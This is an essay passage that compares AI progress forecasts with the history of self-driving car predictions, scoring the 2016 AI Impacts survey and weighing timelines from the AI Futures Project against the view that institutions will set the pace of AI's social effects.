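Waymo needs cars, depots and permits in every city it enters, while an AI company can offer a new model to customers around the world on the same day. As a result, AI use is already more widespread. Lazer and colleagues found that about 45% of American workers use AI for work at least once a month. By comparison, 5–7% of adults say in surveys that they have ever ridden in a driverless car. Many forecasts about AI will therefore become testable much sooner, and fewer can be excused on the grounds that their conditions were not met.

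Litman's most successful argument, that people replace cars slowly, also has no close equivalent for software that updates overnight. But companies replace old computer systems slowly, and the weak gains in old code suggest that this will hold AI back in some places.

AI can also speed up the research that produces better AI, whereas a robotaxi can collect data for its successor but can't design it. If this feedback is strong, AI will progress faster than it has in the past, and forecasters who learned caution from self-driving cars could expect its social effects later than they arrive.

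Several forecasters have already moved their dates earlier. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts when an AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In April 2026, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for this from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group moved its dates slightly earlier again in August and much earlier in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, collects similar changes by others, including the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030, along with the views of sceptics. These are only revised forecasts, so nobody can yet know whether the original dates were too late, and forecasters may move the new ones later.

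Older forecasts can be checked against what happened. In 2016 the research group AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers when each of 32 tasks would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, judged in early 2023 that ten of the tasks had become feasible. The researchers had expected about nine.

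The researchers' Brier score was 0.21 in one published copy of the analysis and 0.19 in another. Both are better than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time. Making all the dates 1.5 times sooner or later worsened the scores to between 0.26 and 0.29, so the researchers weren't consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic.

Although the totals nearly matched, the researchers made mistakes in both directions. They gave eight tasks at least even odds of being achieved by the date Levermore used, but only four had been. The misses included folding laundry and winning at Angry Birds. AI had also achieved six tasks that they gave less than even odds, such as writing good Python code and answering open-ended questions. Someone who had given every task a 28% chance (9 ÷ 32) would have scored about 0.22, almost as well as the researchers. Levermore's method rounded the researchers'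 probabilities down, which may have lowered their accuracy somewhat.

The biggest surprise since then has been in mathematics. The researchers gave AI only a 10% chance of being able to prove top theorems by 2026, and a 50% chance by 2066, but it is already proving them. They also gave AI at least a 50% chance of doing 28 of the 32 tasks by 2026, so scoring the survey again now would test their forecasts much better than the 2023 scoring did.

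AI Impacts asked researchers what a well-funded laboratory could do within a year, and told them to ignore whether the laboratory would choose to do it. The survey therefore does not measure skill at forecasting social effects. It is like asking when someone could build a self-driving car without asking whether people would then sell the cars they already own.

### Will people or capabilities set the pace?

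Two groups published opposing views of AI's pace on the same day in November 2026. One group, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), expect capabilities to keep improving quickly in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, but think the pace of social change will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change. In medicine, for example, they say AI may well find drugs faster while clinical trials still take years. They want people to go on to ask how trials could become faster, rather than stop at the delay. Two of them had already compared AI with electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute.

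Much of the self-driving record supports the argument that people and institutions slow a technology's social effects. Passengers declined to share rides, regional planners left self-driving cars out of their plans, and households keep their cars for many years. Programmers' experience also supports it, since code had to wait for human review.

Kapoor and colleagues cite resistance to self-driving cars, despite the cars being safer than human drivers, as an example of defending the status quo at the expense of progress. Some resistance looks like that. In other cases officials were responding to failures, such as cars that blocked emergency crews, and better technology would have removed much of the objection. The technology itself caused the longest delay, which was in self-driving cars for families. Waymo's record in San Francisco suggests that opinion can change within two years.

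In the AI Futures Project's capabilities forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

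Lifland and colleagues' main evidence is an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues calculate that the use of AI alone has made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, the chance of so large an effect by November 2026 was below 4% even in their most aggressive model.

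The missed dates for self-driving cars are an obvious reason for caution, since Musk, Google and Nissan all confidently predicted dates that were too early. But they wanted to sell cars or attract attention to their projects, while Lifland and colleagues are calling for a pause in AI development, so the same commercial bias doesn't explain their dates. The traffic models are a more useful warning because they all shared the assumption that travel would become easier. Lifland and colleagues use several methods, most of which point to 2027, but some of these rely on the same METR estimate or on Anthropic's figures about itself, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks.

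Definitions could also make AI forecasts hard to judge, as they did when Brooks graded Waymo. An AI company might keep 50 researchers to help its AI when it gets stuck, and people could then argue for years about whether AI had replaced the rest. Lifland and colleagues' milestone depends on which of two teams a company would choose, but no company will ever have to make that choice, so outsiders would have to infer the answer. People may also remember a forecast's headline year and forget the details. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) treated 2027 as the most likely single year for artificial general intelligence, but their median dates were somewhat later.

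Even so, this forecast is easier to score than most forecasts of self-driving cars' social effects, because it has a date, a condition and a rough probability. The forecast will be wrong if 2027 ends with no slowdown and no such AI.

Both groups could be right about their main claims, since AI might replace the best researchers in 2027 while hospitals and courts take another decade to change how they work. The groups disagree more directly about whether very capable AI would remove the human bottlenecks. Kokotajlo and colleagues expect superhuman AI's impact over the next decade to exceed that of the Industrial Revolution. An impact that large would require many institutions to change quickly or stop mattering.

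The company that doubled its pull requests provides some evidence for each side. AI took over much of the reviewing within months, so automation can remove a human bottleneck. But this was a software company that encouraged AI use and paid for as much as its developers wanted, and the gain still took most of a year. Self-driving cars can't settle the question, because a better robotaxi doesn't make passengers share rides or a city rewrite its plans.

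If a superhuman AI researcher arrives, the number of drugs that complete clinical trials each year would be worth tracking. Kapoor and colleagues' view implies that this number will rise much more slowly than the number of promising drugs entering trials, unless regulators and hospitals change how trials work. If both rise quickly without such changes, trials slow progress less than they think. If no such AI arrives in 2027, the AI Futures Project will have been wrong about the date, but the argument about how society would respond will remain untested, as have similar arguments about self-driving cars that families can own.
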